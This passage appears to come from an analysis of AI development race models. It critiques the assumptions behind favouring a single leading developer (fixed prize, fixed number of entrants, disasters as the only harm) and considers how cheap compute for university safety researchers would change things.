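These results give some support to having a clear leader, but they rest on assumptions that favour that answer. The prize is fixed, so a developer far ahead gains nothing by improving its system further, whereas actual developers can earn more from a better system even when nobody is close behind. The number of developers is also fixed, so the model can't show what happens when cheap compute attracts new ones. Most importantly for this dispute, disasters are the only harm to society in the model. It therefore treats one company winning everything as a good outcome if no disaster happens, but the case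 for spreading compute rests largely on concern about the power that company would have.

The model also covers only developers who are trying to win. University researchers who use public chips to test other people's AI models are outside the race, so cheap compute for them doesn't have the effects described above. If they found and published better safety methods, A would rise for every developer, although some might respond by spending less on safety and more on performance.
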